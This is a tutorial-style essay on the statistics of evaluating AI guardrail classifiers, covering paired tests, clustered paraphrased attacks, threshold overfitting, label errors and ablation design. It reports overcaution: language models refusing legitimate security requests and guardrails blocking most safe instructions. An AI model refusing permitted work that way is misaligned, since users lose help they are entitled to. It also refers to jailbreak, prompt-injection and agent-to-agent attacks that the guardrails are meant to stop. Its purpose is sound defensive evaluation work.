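The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the two versions were equally good. A split of 20 against 10 is suggestive but misses the usual 5% cutoff. A split of 110 against 100 is consistent with chance. A paper would report both as the same improvement, say from an FNR of 25% to 24%, so a reader needs b and c as well as the two rates.

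If the researchers treated the paired results as coming from two separate sets of 1,000 prompts, the interval would run from about −2.8 to 4.8 points in either case. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls the gain from pairing "free" because it requires no extra data. The gain is larger when the two systems succeed and fail on the same items more often. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, runs paired comparisons directly on the output of common evaluation tools.

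McNemar's test can show which version is better only if the two have similar false positive rates. Lowering the old version's threshold would also let it catch many harmful prompts that the new version misses, but would usually raise its false positive rate.

Readers can sometimes work out from published figures how many prompts only one of two classifiers judged correctly. Chen compares COGNIT-Guard with a conventional baseline classifier based on word frequencies. Of 607 prompts, COGNIT-Guard judged 600 correctly and the baseline 579. If b is the number that only COGNIT-Guard judged correctly and c the number that only the baseline did, b − c is 21. Chen also gives McNemar's statistic as 14.81. With the usual continuity correction, the statistic is (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), so b + c must be 27, which makes b 24 and c 3. This is strong evidence that COGNIT-Guard is more accurate on prompts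 like these.

COGNIT-Guard falsely flagged one of the 238 benign prompts, and the baseline flagged 14. Chen compares these FPRs with Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of results as separate samples even though they come from the same prompts, and gets a p-value of 0.0008. McNemar's test, which pairs the results by prompt, would give 0.0002 if the baseline also flagged the prompt that COGNIT-Guard flagged, and 0.001 if it did not. The choice of test makes no practical difference here, but it would with a smaller gap.

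### Paraphrases, turns and other clusters

All these calculations assume the items are independent. Guardrail test sets often break this assumption because researchers have an LLM paraphrase each of a few hundred attacks, or count every turn of a conversation as a separate item. A guardrail that misses one paraphrase will probably miss others. If the 20 prompts that only the new version caught were paraphrases of two attacks, and the ten that only the old version caught were paraphrases of a third, the evidence would be closer to two independent items against one than to 20 against ten.

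Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of items per cluster and ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose a test set has 100 attacks with ten paraphrases each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 5.5, so the 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 182 independent ones. For an FNR of 25%, the margin of error grows from 2.7 points to 6.3.

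Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95% intervals were the same width in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

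The value of ρ was about 0.74 for those templates but only about 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software repository. Miller found that, in reading tests with several questions per passage, allowing for clusters tripled the standard error on one test but raised it by only 10% on another. No default value of ρ is safe for a guardrail, so researchers have to estimate it from the data.

One remedy is to bootstrap over clusters, which means drawing whole attacks or conversations with replacement, keeping all the items in each, and recomputing the error rate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrased questions. But the method needs enough clusters. In Qiu's experiment, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. With programming tasks from only two repositories,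 coverage was 53%, and with one repository it was zero, because every resample was the same. Qiu instead estimated ρ from separate data and widened the ordinary interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect, which brought coverage on the clustered mathematics sets back to 93–98%.

A cluster can also span the training and test data. Chen removed exact duplicates from the data set, then removed 28 harmful prompts that appeared in both the training and test files. Exact matching would not find a paraphrase of a training prompt. Anglin recommends splitting the data by cluster, so that everything from one source falls on the same side of the split.

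### Choosing on the test set

Suppose a team tries ten variants of a guardrail on 100 harmful prompts, and every variant has a true FNR of 25%. The observed FNRs will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If the variants' errors are independent, the lowest of the ten will average about 18%, so the team will report a seven-point improvement that does not exist. With 1,000 prompts, the lowest would average about 23%. Real variants share many of their errors, which makes the effect smaller, but the lowest observed FNR is still too low on average. Choosing a threshold or a set of weights by its results on the test set has the same effect.

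The standard protection is to train on one part of the data, choose thresholds and variants on a second (the validation set), and measure the error rates on a third. Chen chose the live cascade's threshold of 0.70 this way. However, Chen ran the offline sweep on test items and picked out 0.80 from it as the best trade-off between speed and accuracy, so the 0.00% FPR at that threshold is probably somewhat too low.

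*GuardNet* (Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026), a more serious case, describes a detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections that averages the scores of three small neural networks. On a test of 50 LLM-written prompts, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65 increased the detector's F1 from 0.77 to 0.92. Neves and colleagues present this as evidence that thresholds need careful calibration, and warn that tuning the threshold on the final test set would make the results too optimistic.

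It is unclear whether they followed their own advice. They write in one place that they calibrated the threshold on a validation set, and in another that they used a separate hold-out set. But in the caption to their chart of F1 scores, they describe the scores as the *maximum* values from sweeping the threshold on the 50 prompts. If the caption is right, the 50 prompts served as a validation set, there was no separate test set, and the 0.92 is the kind of result they warn about. They also used those prompts to compare at least eight versions of the system. By their descriptions, one earlier ensemble had the same three networks, averaging and threshold, yet its F1 was 0.87.

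If about half of the 50 prompts were harmful, one more false negative would lower F1 by about two points. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that the set is too small to support claims of statistical significance, and that the LLM may have reproduced attacks that are already public.

The paper also tests GuardNet on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public benchmark, and describes this as a blind evaluation. The prompts may have been new to GuardNet, but the threshold was not chosen blind, because the reported F1 of 0.714, at a threshold of 0.80, is again the best value from a sweep on the test prompts. F1 at 0.65 could only be equal or lower. At 0.80, recall was 85% and the FPR was 53%. These figures fit a test set that is half harmful, on which a guardrail that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 0.667.

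### Which benign items

An interval covers the uncertainty from drawing a limited number of items from one source, but not how results would change with a different source. Chen trained a second version of COGNIT-Guard with some general safety examples added. It again flagged one of 238 benign legal and compliance questions, but it flagged 279 of 1,406 harmless items (19.8%) from a broader Chinese safety benchmark. Chance can't explain this gap. Part of it may come from the format, since Chen converted multiple-choice questions into prompts for the broader benchmark test.

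Benign test items usually come from ordinary traffic or from a set of harmless prompts that share vocabulary with attacks. A sample of ordinary traffic shows how often the guardrail will wrongly flag a typical user's prompts, but it contains few prompts that are hard to judge. The prompts that resemble attacks test whether the guardrail can distinguish a prompt's subject from its purpose, but the FPR on them will be far higher than in deployment.

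A guardrail's overall false positive rate (FPR) and its FPR on a particular kind of request can't replace each other. Suppose a guardrail flags 0.1% of ordinary harmless requests and 10% of harmless requests about computer security, and the security requests make up 0.5% of benign traffic. The overall FPR is 0.15%, which seems fine. But a third of all false positives are security requests, and people who make those requests have one in ten of them blocked.

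Campbell (2026) explains in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* that security work is so exposed to this because defenders' questions use the same words as an attacker's when they analyse malware, study exploits or scan their own networks for weaknesses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), the Scale AI study behind that article, collected 2,390 interactions, all with legitimate requests, from a competition in which student teams defended live systems against professional attackers. The study measured refusals by three language models released in 2024, not flags by separate guardrail classifiers, so its rates are not FPRs for any guardrail. It is still a good source of realistic hard benign items.

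The models refused 12.2% of the requests. They refused 30.5% of those that contained a word such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. The published totals imply that only about 118 requests contained such a word and that the models refused 36 of them, so the 95% interval for the 30.5% rate is about 23% to 39%. This interval may be too narrow, because students on the same team facing the same attack probably sent similar requests.

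Refusal rates also varied by task, from 0% for log analysis to 43.8% for system hardening (making a system's settings more secure). A benign test set with a lot of log analysis would have made the same models look much less restrictive.

Researchers who build a hard benign set by searching for alarming words will miss many of the difficult prompts. Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. They got an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than guessing, when they used only the attack vocabulary and any claims of authorisation, and 0.827 when they used numerical representations of the whole prompt.

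### Wrong labels

When error rates are near 1%, mistakes in the labels can be as common as mistakes by the guardrail. If a share e of the items labelled benign are really harmful, then

observed FPR = (1 − e) · FPR + e · recall,

assuming the guardrail catches the mislabelled items as often as other harmful ones. Take guardrail A from the earlier example at a threshold of 3.090, where its FPR is 0.1% and its recall 46%. With 1% of the benign labels wrong, its observed FPR would be 0.56%. A better guardrail with the same true FPR and a recall of 90% would have an observed FPR of 1.0%. It would seem to raise nearly twice as many false alarms because it caught more of the harmful items that the annotators had missed. In practice mislabelled items tend to be borderline, so guardrails probably catch fewer of them and the distortion is smaller.

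Wrong labels affect the FNR in a similar way. If a guardrail truly misses 1% of harmful items, and 1% of the items labelled harmful are really benign, its observed FNR will be about 2%, because the benign items it correctly lets through are counted as misses.

Two annotators labelled each of Chen's prompts, and a third settled disagreements. The first two had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so if the two classes were roughly balanced, the annotators disagreed on about 4% of prompts. At that rate, they would have disagreed on about ten of the 238 benign prompts. Chen reports one false positive, so if the third annotator settled even one of those disagreements wrongly, the labelling error would be as large as the reported count.

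Automatic labels can be much worse. Campbell and colleagues used a list of phrases such as "I can't help" to decide whether a model had refused. Three of them checked 200 responses by hand and agreed with the phrase list on 80%. The list counted 50% of the responses as refusals, and the humans counted 35%. So 35 of the 100 apparent refusals were not refusals, and the list missed five real ones.

The researchers conclude that their refusal rates are upper bounds, but this does not quite follow. The list counted half of the 200 checked responses as refusals but only 12.2% of the full data set, so the 200 can't be a typical sample. If the team checked 100 responses that the list counted as refusals and 100 that it did not, applying the same error rates to the full data would give about 294 real refusals, against the 291 reported. The wrongly counted refusals and the missed ones would almost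 cancel in the total, although about a third of the responses counted as refusals would not be refusals. They might not cancel within a smaller group, such as the 118 requests with attack vocabulary.

If researchers relabel only the items that a guardrail seems to get wrong, every correction improves its score. When the guardrail passes a harmful item that was mislabelled as benign, the error still counts as a correct decision. It is fairer to also relabel a random sample of the items the guardrail seems to get right, and to hide its decisions from the people relabelling.

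## How to design a component ablation

Once researchers can measure a guardrail's error rates, they can remove one of its parts and measure the rates again, but what they learn depends on how they remove the part.

Suppose a guardrail has one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and a developer wonders whether the answer classifier is worth keeping. This could mean any of three questions, each of which needs a different experiment: whether the current system needs the classifier, whether a system built without it would do as well, or whether it is useful by itself.

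To find out whether the current system needs the answer classifier, the developer can switch it off, leave everything else alone and rerun the test. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, calls this the leave-one-out design. It takes little compute because nobody retrains anything, but it can exaggerate what a developer would lose by building the system without that part. For example, a single model that reads the prompt and the answer together may learn to rely mostly on the answer. It would then do badly when the answer is missing, even if a model trained on prompts alone might do nearly as well as the original did with both.

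The second question therefore requires retraining. So does ablating a training stage, because a stage can't be switched off after training. *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes a guardrail that reasons about a safety policy before giving a verdict. Its developers left out two training stages, one at a time. The first teaches the model to reason from the policy to a decision, and the second links the model's internal representations of the reasoning and the decision. They also tried replacing the second stage with other training methods. The engineering guide calls this a component swap and describes it as the most rigorous design when a part has a natural simpler counterpart.

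To see whether a component helps by itself, researchers add it to a baseline that has no other guardrail. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) does this with a prompt filter called Jev. An LLM answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts without the filter and 17 with it. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 3 to 27 out of 250, and the filter was responsible for 24 of the 27.

This result also depends on the baseline. Jev blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the number of harmful prompts answered fell by only 510, because the LLM would have refused the other 188 anyway. The same filter would have seemed less useful in front of an LLM that refused more of these prompts.

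### What to put in place of the missing part

If later code expects a number from the removed component, the ablation has to supply a replacement. Researchers face the same problem when they disable a neuron in a neural network. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes three common solutions: setting the value to zero, using its average over a data set, or using its value on some other input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls all three "total" ablation, in contrast to adding random noise, which removes only some of the information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices needed to specify this kind of ablation, including the replacement value, and earlier studies combined these choices in many different ways.

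For a guardrail that adds up two signals, each between 0 and 1, the effects are easy to work out. Replacing the second signal with zero treats every item as harmless on that signal, so all scores fall or stay the same and more items get through at the old threshold. Replacing it with its average adds the same constant to every score instead. Zero and the average therefore rank the items identically and give the same AUROC, but they need different thresholds. (The average will also be higher on a test set that is half harmful than on ordinary traffic.)

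Replacing an item's signal with that of another item chosen at random keeps the usual spread of values but adds noise to the ranking, so AUROC will usually be lower than with a constant. The drop in AUROC then includes both the loss of a useful signal and the harm done by a misleading one. If a neural network combines the signals, even the choice between zero and the average as the constant can change the ranking, and zero may be a value that never appeared in training.

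### What to keep the same

Researchers should test every variant on the same items, with the same labels and judge. If they retrain anything, they should use the same training data, the same number of training steps and a similar amount of tuning. Tuning is easy to forget. If a team spends weeks adjusting the full system, then runs each reduced version once with those settings, the missing parts will look more useful than they are.

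Random seeds matter too, because training the same network from different starting values can give different error rates. The engineering guide recommends testing ablated variants on the same seeds and under the same conditions as the main system, and warns against relying on one seed at one operating point. Removing a part usually shifts the scores, so researchers should reset the threshold for each variant by a common rule. For example, SciTrace adds 0.4 to its score for a dangerous sequence of calls. Without that part, the score could never exceed 0.6, and a threshold of 0.5 would block far fewer calls however good the remaining signals were.

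Removing a component often also removes parameters or computation. If a guardrail averages the scores of three different networks and researchers drop one, errors may rise simply because an average of two is noisier than an average of three. A fairer control would replace the third network with a second copy of one of the others, trained from a new seed. If the guardrail also uses a second LLM's output, researchers can compare it with a version that runs the first LLM twice. To test an instruction in a prompt, they can replace it with neutral text of about the same length.

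### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose a guardrail has one check for prompts, another for answers, and a weaker third check that always stays on. The developer tests all four on/off combinations of the first two checks, setting the threshold each time to give an FPR of 1%. The table shows invented FNRs.

| | Answer check on | Answer check off |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt check on | 25% | 25% |
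| Prompt check off | 25% | 80% |

Removing both checks would let through 80% of attacks, but a leave-one-out table would omit that result. It would contain only the three cells with 25%, which show that removing either check alone has no effect, so a developer might reasonably conclude that both can be removed.

The interaction between the two checks measures this:

interaction = FNR(both) − FNR(prompt check only) − FNR(answer check only) + FNR(neither).

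Here it is 25 − 25 − 25 + 80, or 55 points. The prompt check lowers the FNR by 55 points when the answer check is off and by nothing when it is on, and the interaction is the difference between those two effects. With an error rate, a positive interaction means that the parts achieve less together than the sum of what they achieve separately. A negative one means they achieve more, and zero means their effects simply add up. (With recall the signs are reversed.)

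Suppose the two checks work only as a pair, so the FNR is 25% with both on and 80% otherwise. Adding either one alone would not lower the FNR. Removing either one from the pair would raise it by 55 points, so the effects in a leave-one-out table would add up to 110 points, although the two checks together lower the FNR by only 55.

A positive interaction doesn't prove that two components duplicate each other. If two checks each miss half of all attacks and their errors are independent, the FNR is 100% with neither, 50% with one and 25% with both, an interaction of 25 points. To test for duplication, compare the joint FNR with the product of the separate ones. Jev let through 22 of the 720 harmful prompts, or 3.1%, and the LLM alone answered 73.2% of them. If the two failed independently, about 16 prompts would get past both. In fact 17 did, so there is little sign that their failures overlap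 more than chance would predict. Even so, the LLM's own refusals stopped 193 prompts without Jev and only five with it.

Some papers add parts one after another and report the gain at each step, but the gain measured for each part then depends on the order. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an agent that researches a question and writes a report, with guards at several stages. Adding a guard on the input raised the defence success rate from 32.4% to 45.1%. A guard on the agent's plan then added 3.4 points, and the remaining guards added another 5.3. The paper concludes that most of the safety gain occurs at the input stage. But the input guard was added first, so its measured gain includes any attacks it stopped that a later guard would also have caught.

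Adding that input guard also cut the over-refusal rate from 13.7% to 6.4%. A guard that only blocks requests can't reduce refusals, so either the guard did something else as well or the results varied between runs.

Testing every combination avoids these problems but takes 2^n variants for n parts. When that is too many, the engineering guide suggests a fractional factorial design, which tests a planned subset of the combinations but still lets researchers estimate the main effects and some of the interactions. Estimating an interaction also takes more data than estimating the effect of a single removal, because it combines four measured rates instead of two. With independent samples of equal size, its margin of error is about 1.4 times as wide.

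### Sharing the credit

The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each part a single number even when parts interact. Imagine switching the parts on one at a time and recording how much each improves the result when it joins. A part's Shapley value is its average improvement over every possible order. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses it to credit language models that work in a team, gives the formula as

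φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parts, v(S) is the performance with only the parts in S switched on, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out part i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before part i. The values always add up to the performance that all the parts create together. In the example where either check was enough, each gets half of the 55 points.

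*MAS-Guard* (2026) provides enough data to calculate Shapley values for a real guardrail that protects teams of LLM agents. It tests all eight combinations of three parts: checks on individual agents, fixed rules about message formats and routes, and checks by a language model on message topics. Attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time with none of the parts and 4.8% with all three. The table shows how three methods divide that 22.3-point reduction among the parts.

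| Part | Added alone | Removed from the full system | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on individual agents | 19.3 | 17.2 | 18.05 |
| Fixed rules | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Topic checks | 5.4 | 2.9 | 3.95 |
| Sum | 25.4 | 20.4 | 22.30 |

The components overlap somewhat, so the gains from adding each one alone sum to more than their combined effect, and the losses from removing each one alone sum to less. All three methods rank the components in the same order. The fixed rules contribute less than the published margins of error, which range from 0.5 to 1.1 points.

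The ranking depends on the mix of attacks. About a third of the test attacks came from OverThink, a benchmark of attacks that use decoy problems to waste a model's effort. Used alone, the checks on individual agents cut the success rate of these attacks from 34.5% to zero. On ACIArena, where malicious instructions spread from one agent to another, the same checks had almost no effect (24.0% to 23.8%), while the topic checks alone halved the success rate to 12.0%. If the test had included more attacks of the second kind, the topic checks would have appeared to contribute more.

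Exact Shapley values require testing all 2^n variants, which is 8 for three parts, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. This is practical when the parts can be switched on and off, but rarely when each variant needs retraining. Researchers can instead average over a random sample of the orders in which parts are added, though this makes the estimates noisier. The method also works when parts are replaced rather than removed. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) replaces the default modules of an agent with test versions in every combination.

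A Shapley value averages a component's effect over many systems, most of which nobody would deploy, so it can be a poor guide to what to remove. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five parts of an LLM agent. On 100 school mathematics questions, the full agent got 24% right. It got 42% right without planning, and 43% without planning or memory. Planning's Shapley value was −5.7 points, but removing planning from the full agent raised accuracy by 18 points. If you are running the full agent, the 18-point gain is the more useful figure, though it is a rough estimate because it comes from only 100 questions.

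### Removing instructions from an alert filter

In many ablations, the components are instructions in a prompt. In *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to review each alert from Burp Suite, a program that scans websites for security flaws, and dismiss the ones it judged false. On 200 test cases, the scanner raised 91 alerts, 70 real and 21 false.

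Sun and colleagues removed each of the prompt's five elements (E1 to E5) separately, then three together. The scanner raised 21 false alarms, so the reported percentages convert exactly to counts, and each false alarm moves the dismissal rate by 4.8 points.

| Elements removed | False alarms dismissed, of 21 | Real flaws kept, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 54 |
| E1, a guide to the page layout | 11 | 50 |
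| E2, where to look for evidence | 11 | 52 |
| E3, a checklist against imagined evidence | 7 | 56 |
| E4, a warning about misleading text | 11 | 49 |
| E5, how to handle unusual error pages | 5 | 59 |
| E1, E2 and E4 together | 7 | 58 |

When E1, E2 or E4 was removed alone, the LLM dismissed one more false alarm, which suggests that each element slightly hinders dismissal. If those effects added up, removing all three would have led to 13 dismissals, but it led to seven, perhaps because any two of these elements can make up for the loss of the third. Sun and colleagues didn't remove them in pairs, so it isn't clear which ones overlap.

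They draw a different conclusion, that E3 acts as a "safety net" for E5. The evidence for this is weak. When E5 was removed and E3 kept, dismissals fell from ten to five, the largest drop from any single removal, and a good backup should have prevented most of it. They didn't run the direct test, which is to remove E3 and E5 together. If the two effects added up, that version would dismiss two false alarms, and if E3 were a backup for E5, it would dismiss fewer than two. With only 21 false alarms in total, such a small difference would be hard to detect.

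Sun and colleagues recommend joint removals as a standard part of prompt ablations, and the result for E1, E2 and E4 supports this. They acknowledge that they have little data and treat all these differences as only suggestive. Their 95% interval for the full prompt's dismissal rate runs from 19% to 76%. Three repeated runs gave the same dismissal rate, which rules out much randomness in the LLM but doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the small number of alerts.

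E5 may not help on other websites, because it was written for the error pages of WebGoat, one of the two practice websites in the test. Without E5, the LLM dismissed none of WebGoat's five false alarms.

### Two changes to a cruise-control filter

*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete 2x2 ablation of a filter for adaptive cruise control. The filter checks a driving program's commands before the car carries them out. It predicts the result of each command under several assumptions about the car's weight, the slope of the road and the response of the engine and brakes. If any prediction puts the car too close to the vehicle in front, allowing for a safety margin, the filter changes the command.

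The adaptive filter differs from the fixed one in two ways. It widens the margin when its recent predictions have been poor, and it drops assumptions that fit the recent data badly. Zhou and colleagues tested both changes separately and together on 180 simulated drives. The table shows how many drives were safe.

| | Fixed margin | Updated margin |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all assumptions | 144 | 161 |
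| Drop poorly fitting assumptions | 144 | 161 |

The interaction is zero, and updating the margin accounts for the whole gain of 17 drives (9.4 points, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 15.6). The four versions used the same starting positions, random seeds, limits on acceleration, emergency braking and method of solving for the new command, so none of those can explain the gain. Dropping assumptions might still save computing time, but Zhou and colleagues timed only complete systems, so we can't tell from their results.

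The 2x2 ablation also leaves open why updating the margin helped. The updated margin could never be smaller than the fixed one, so the benefit might come from a larger margin rather than from adjusting it during the drive. In a component swap in the same paper, the researchers chose the best of eight constant margins on one set of drives and compared it with the adaptive filter on another. The constant margin was safe on 162 of 180 drives and the adaptive filter on 158, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A well-chosen constant may therefore work just as well.

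Another comparison in the paper changed two things at once. Adding a particular prediction model to a simpler version of the filter raised the number of safe drives from 97 to 140 out of 180. But each command then had to satisfy two predictions instead of one, which makes the filter stricter however good the second prediction is. Zhou and colleagues point this out and don't attribute the gain to the new model alone.

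### What an ablation table should state

The table and its caption should give a reader:

- what replaced each missing part, and whether the researchers retrained or retuned the rest
- the parameters and computation that each variant uses
- how they set each variant's threshold, and on which data
- both error rates as counts with their denominators, plus an interval for the difference from the full system on the same items
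- the number of seeds, and how far the results varied between them
- every variant they ran, including joint removals of parts that could plausibly cover for each other.

Testing more variants makes a chance result more likely. Five removals, each measured on two error rates, make ten comparisons. If no part had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant at the usual 5% level about 40% of the time. The engineering guide recommends correcting for this, for instance by dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons.

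Papers often leave results on harmless tasks out of their ablations. The ablation table in *MAS-Guard* gives attack success rates for all eight combinations of the guardrail's three parts, but not the agents' scores on harmless tasks. Elsewhere the paper reports that the average score on those tasks was 50.0% with no guardrail and 48.4% with the full one. That drop is within the margin of error, but if it is real, the ablation can't show which part caused it.

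## Why a change can lower one error rate and raise the other

Adding or removing a part of a guardrail often lowers the FPR and raises the FNR, or the reverse. The change may have shifted the scores, so that the old threshold now gives a different point on the same ROC curve (recall plotted against FPR). Or it may have altered how well the scores separate harmful items from benign ones, which gives the guardrail a new curve. The difference matters because a developer can move along the same curve just by changing the threshold.

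Guardrail A from the earlier sections illustrates both. The table shows three changes to its scores, with the threshold left at 2.326. The last column gives the FNR the original guardrail would have if its threshold were moved to match the changed guardrail's FPR.

| Change to the scores | FPR | FNR | FNR of the original at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Add 0.5 to every score | 3.4% | 12% | 12% |
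| Lower the harmful mean from 3 to 2.5 | 1% | 43% | 25% |
| Lower the harmful mean to 2.5, then add 1 to every score | 9.2% | 12% | 4.7% |

Adding 0.5 to every score halves the misses, but lowering the threshold by 0.5 would have the same effect. Lowering the harmful mean makes the guardrail worse at telling the two groups apart, which raises the FNR and leaves the FPR unchanged. The guardrail in the last row is also worse at telling them apart, yet its FNR falls from 25% to 12%. If a paper reported only recall, this would look like an improvement.

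If both error rates fall, the new version is better on that test set, at least near that operating point, and if both rise, it is worse. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, for example, Llama Guard's FPR was much higher when it checked the agent's plan than when it checked the instruction, as the first section described. It also missed more attacks when it checked the plan (48% against 40%), so checking the plan was worse on both measures. When the rates move in opposite directions, a reader needs more information to judge which version is better.

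### Matched comparison

In a matched comparison, researchers set each version's threshold to give the same FPR and then compare the FNRs. For the guardrail in the last row above, they would raise the threshold until the FPR was back to 1%. The guardrail would then miss 43% of harmful requests, compared with 25% for the original.

Researchers can instead match on recall if they need to hold that rate steady. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a system that searches satellite data for internal waves, which travel beneath the ocean surface. Its developers hold recall at 80% and compare precision, because a false alarm takes up an expert's time, while a randomly missed wave can turn up in a later pass. They keep a change only if it raises precision by more than 0.021, a margin they set in advance from the variation between training seeds.

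Sometimes one of the systems being compared has no threshold to adjust. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity screening of genetic designs, tests a classifier that gives scores against language models that each have a single operating point. The paper compares the classifier's recall with each model's at that model's FPR. Under one interpretation of Claude Opus 4.8's answers, the model caught 28% of the hazardous records at an FPR of 1.5%, while the classifier caught 92% at the same FPR.

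The match is only approximate, because about five of the 362 harmless records determine the classifier's threshold. Its true FPR at that threshold could be from about 0.5% to 3.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no false positives, so there was no useful FPR at which to compare it.

### When a paper gives one point per version

Most ablation tables give only one pair of error rates for each version, so a reader can't compare the versions at the same false positive rate or the same false negative rate. But the reader can still work out a minimum for how well the original could have performed.

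Suppose the original has recall R and false-positive rate F. Its developers could make it more lenient by ignoring a random share of its flags, which would lower both rates in proportion. They could make it stricter by also flagging a random share of the items it passes. So at some other false-positive rate f, the original can reach a recall of at least

R × f/F if f is below F, and

R + (1 − R)(f − F)/(1 − F) if f is above F.

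If a changed classifier has a higher false positive rate (FPR), its recall can be compared with what the original would achieve by flagging extra inputs at random until it reached the same FPR. If the changed version has lower recall than this baseline, it is worse than the original at that FPR. If its recall is higher, the comparison is inconclusive, because a sensible change to the original's threshold would normally also do better than random flags.

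In the embodied-agent benchmark, two guardrails, EMBGuard and Llama Guard, received either the text alone or the text with an image of what the agent could see. Adding the image always cut false alarms but let more attacks through. The table covers checks on the agent's plan and averages catches over five kinds of attack.

| Guardrail and planning model | FPR, text → with image | Attacks caught, text → with image | Caught by randomly ignoring text-only flags |
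|---|---|---|---|
| EMBGuard, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.76% → 18.12% | 59.7% → 30.6% | 40.4% |
| EMBGuard, GPT-4o | 31.10% → 19.40% | 62.0% → 33.8% | 38.7% |
| Llama Guard, GPT-4o | 21.67% → 11.71% | 55.6% → 33.9% | 30.0% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the planner, adding the image lowered EMBGuard's FPR. If the developers had instead ignored about a third of its text-only flags at random, EMBGuard would have reached the same FPR and caught more attacks. So the image probably made EMBGuard worse at distinguishing attacks from safe tasks, as well as more lenient, though the evidence is not conclusive because each FPR comes from only about 300 safe tasks. Llama Guard's rates aren't enough to tell whether the image made it worse at distinguishing them or only more lenient.

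With DeepSeek-V3.2, the agent completed more safe tasks when EMBGuard had the image (50.7%, against 45.2% without it), but it also carried out more harmful ones (27.3% against 18.2%). The researchers suggest that the image dilutes the warning signs in the text because it mostly shows ordinary household content.

The RoboSafe guardrail had the lowest miss rate in the benchmark with GPT-4o, letting through 7.2% of attacks, but it also stopped 91% of safe instructions. A guardrail that flagged 91% of everything at random would catch 91% of attacks, and RoboSafe caught 92.8%. The researchers attribute its low miss rate to checking every action just before the agent carries it out, but nearly all of the effect could come from how often it intervenes. They acknowledge that the resulting agent is practically unusable.

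### DreamGuard's ablation

The ablation in *DreamGuard* includes much larger swings. The guardrail protects agents that use tools. Its "recurrent world model" keeps a running summary of what the agent has done and predicts the situation after the next action. From this prediction, one component estimates the immediate hazard and another estimates risk that builds up over several steps. The guardrail then combines these estimates over time.

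The developers removed seven parts, one at a time, and tested each version on agent runs from the ASSE-Security benchmark. The last column shows the random-flag calculation applied to the full version.

| Part removed | Recall | FPR | F1 | Minimum recall of the full version at that FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9% | 77.2% |
| Recurrent world model | 100.0% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 93.3% |
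| Prediction of the next state | 76.1% | 25.4% | 76.3% | 81.1% |
| Immediate-hazard estimate | 37.5% | 7.1% | 52.1% | 55.9% |
| Long-term risk estimate | 83.4% | 24.9% | 80.9% | 81.0% |
| Combining of evidence over time | 70.1% | 10.9% | 77.8% | 77.5% |
| World-model pretraining | 100.0% | 92.0% | 70.3% | 98.0% |
| Training on risk labels | 64.1% | 2.4% | 77.1% | 18.9% |

Without the recurrent world model, the guardrail caught every unsafe run but also intervened in nearly three quarters of the safe ones. F1 fell by only 8.2 points, which makes the damage look modest. The F1 that a useless guardrail would get on this test helps explain why.

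The paper's figures are enough to work that out. If π is the share of unsafe runs,

F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F].

A recall of 100%, an FPR of 73.7% and an F1 of 74.7% imply that π, the share of runs that should be flagged, is 52%, and the other rows are consistent with this. A guardrail that flagged every run would have a recall and an FPR of 100%, and an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), or about 68.5%. The F1 of the version without the world model is therefore only six points higher than that of flagging everything, and the F1 of the version without pretraining is less than two points higher.

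F1 is also misleading for the version without the immediate-hazard estimate. That version is much more selective than flagging everything, yet its F1 of 52.1% is well below the score for doing so. When about half the runs in a test set are unsafe, a guardrail can get a high F1 by flagging often. If only 1% of runs were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, F1 would be 13.5% for the full guardrail, 2.7% without the world model and about 2% for flagging everything.

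Taken at face value, the table shows that next-state prediction, the immediate-hazard estimate and the combining of evidence each help the guardrail tell unsafe runs from safe ones. Removing any one of them left recall below what the full version could reach by flagging additional runs at random. The other four rows, including the one for the world model, are inconclusive. The full guardrail might also catch every unsafe run if its threshold were low enough to flag 73.7% of safe ones.

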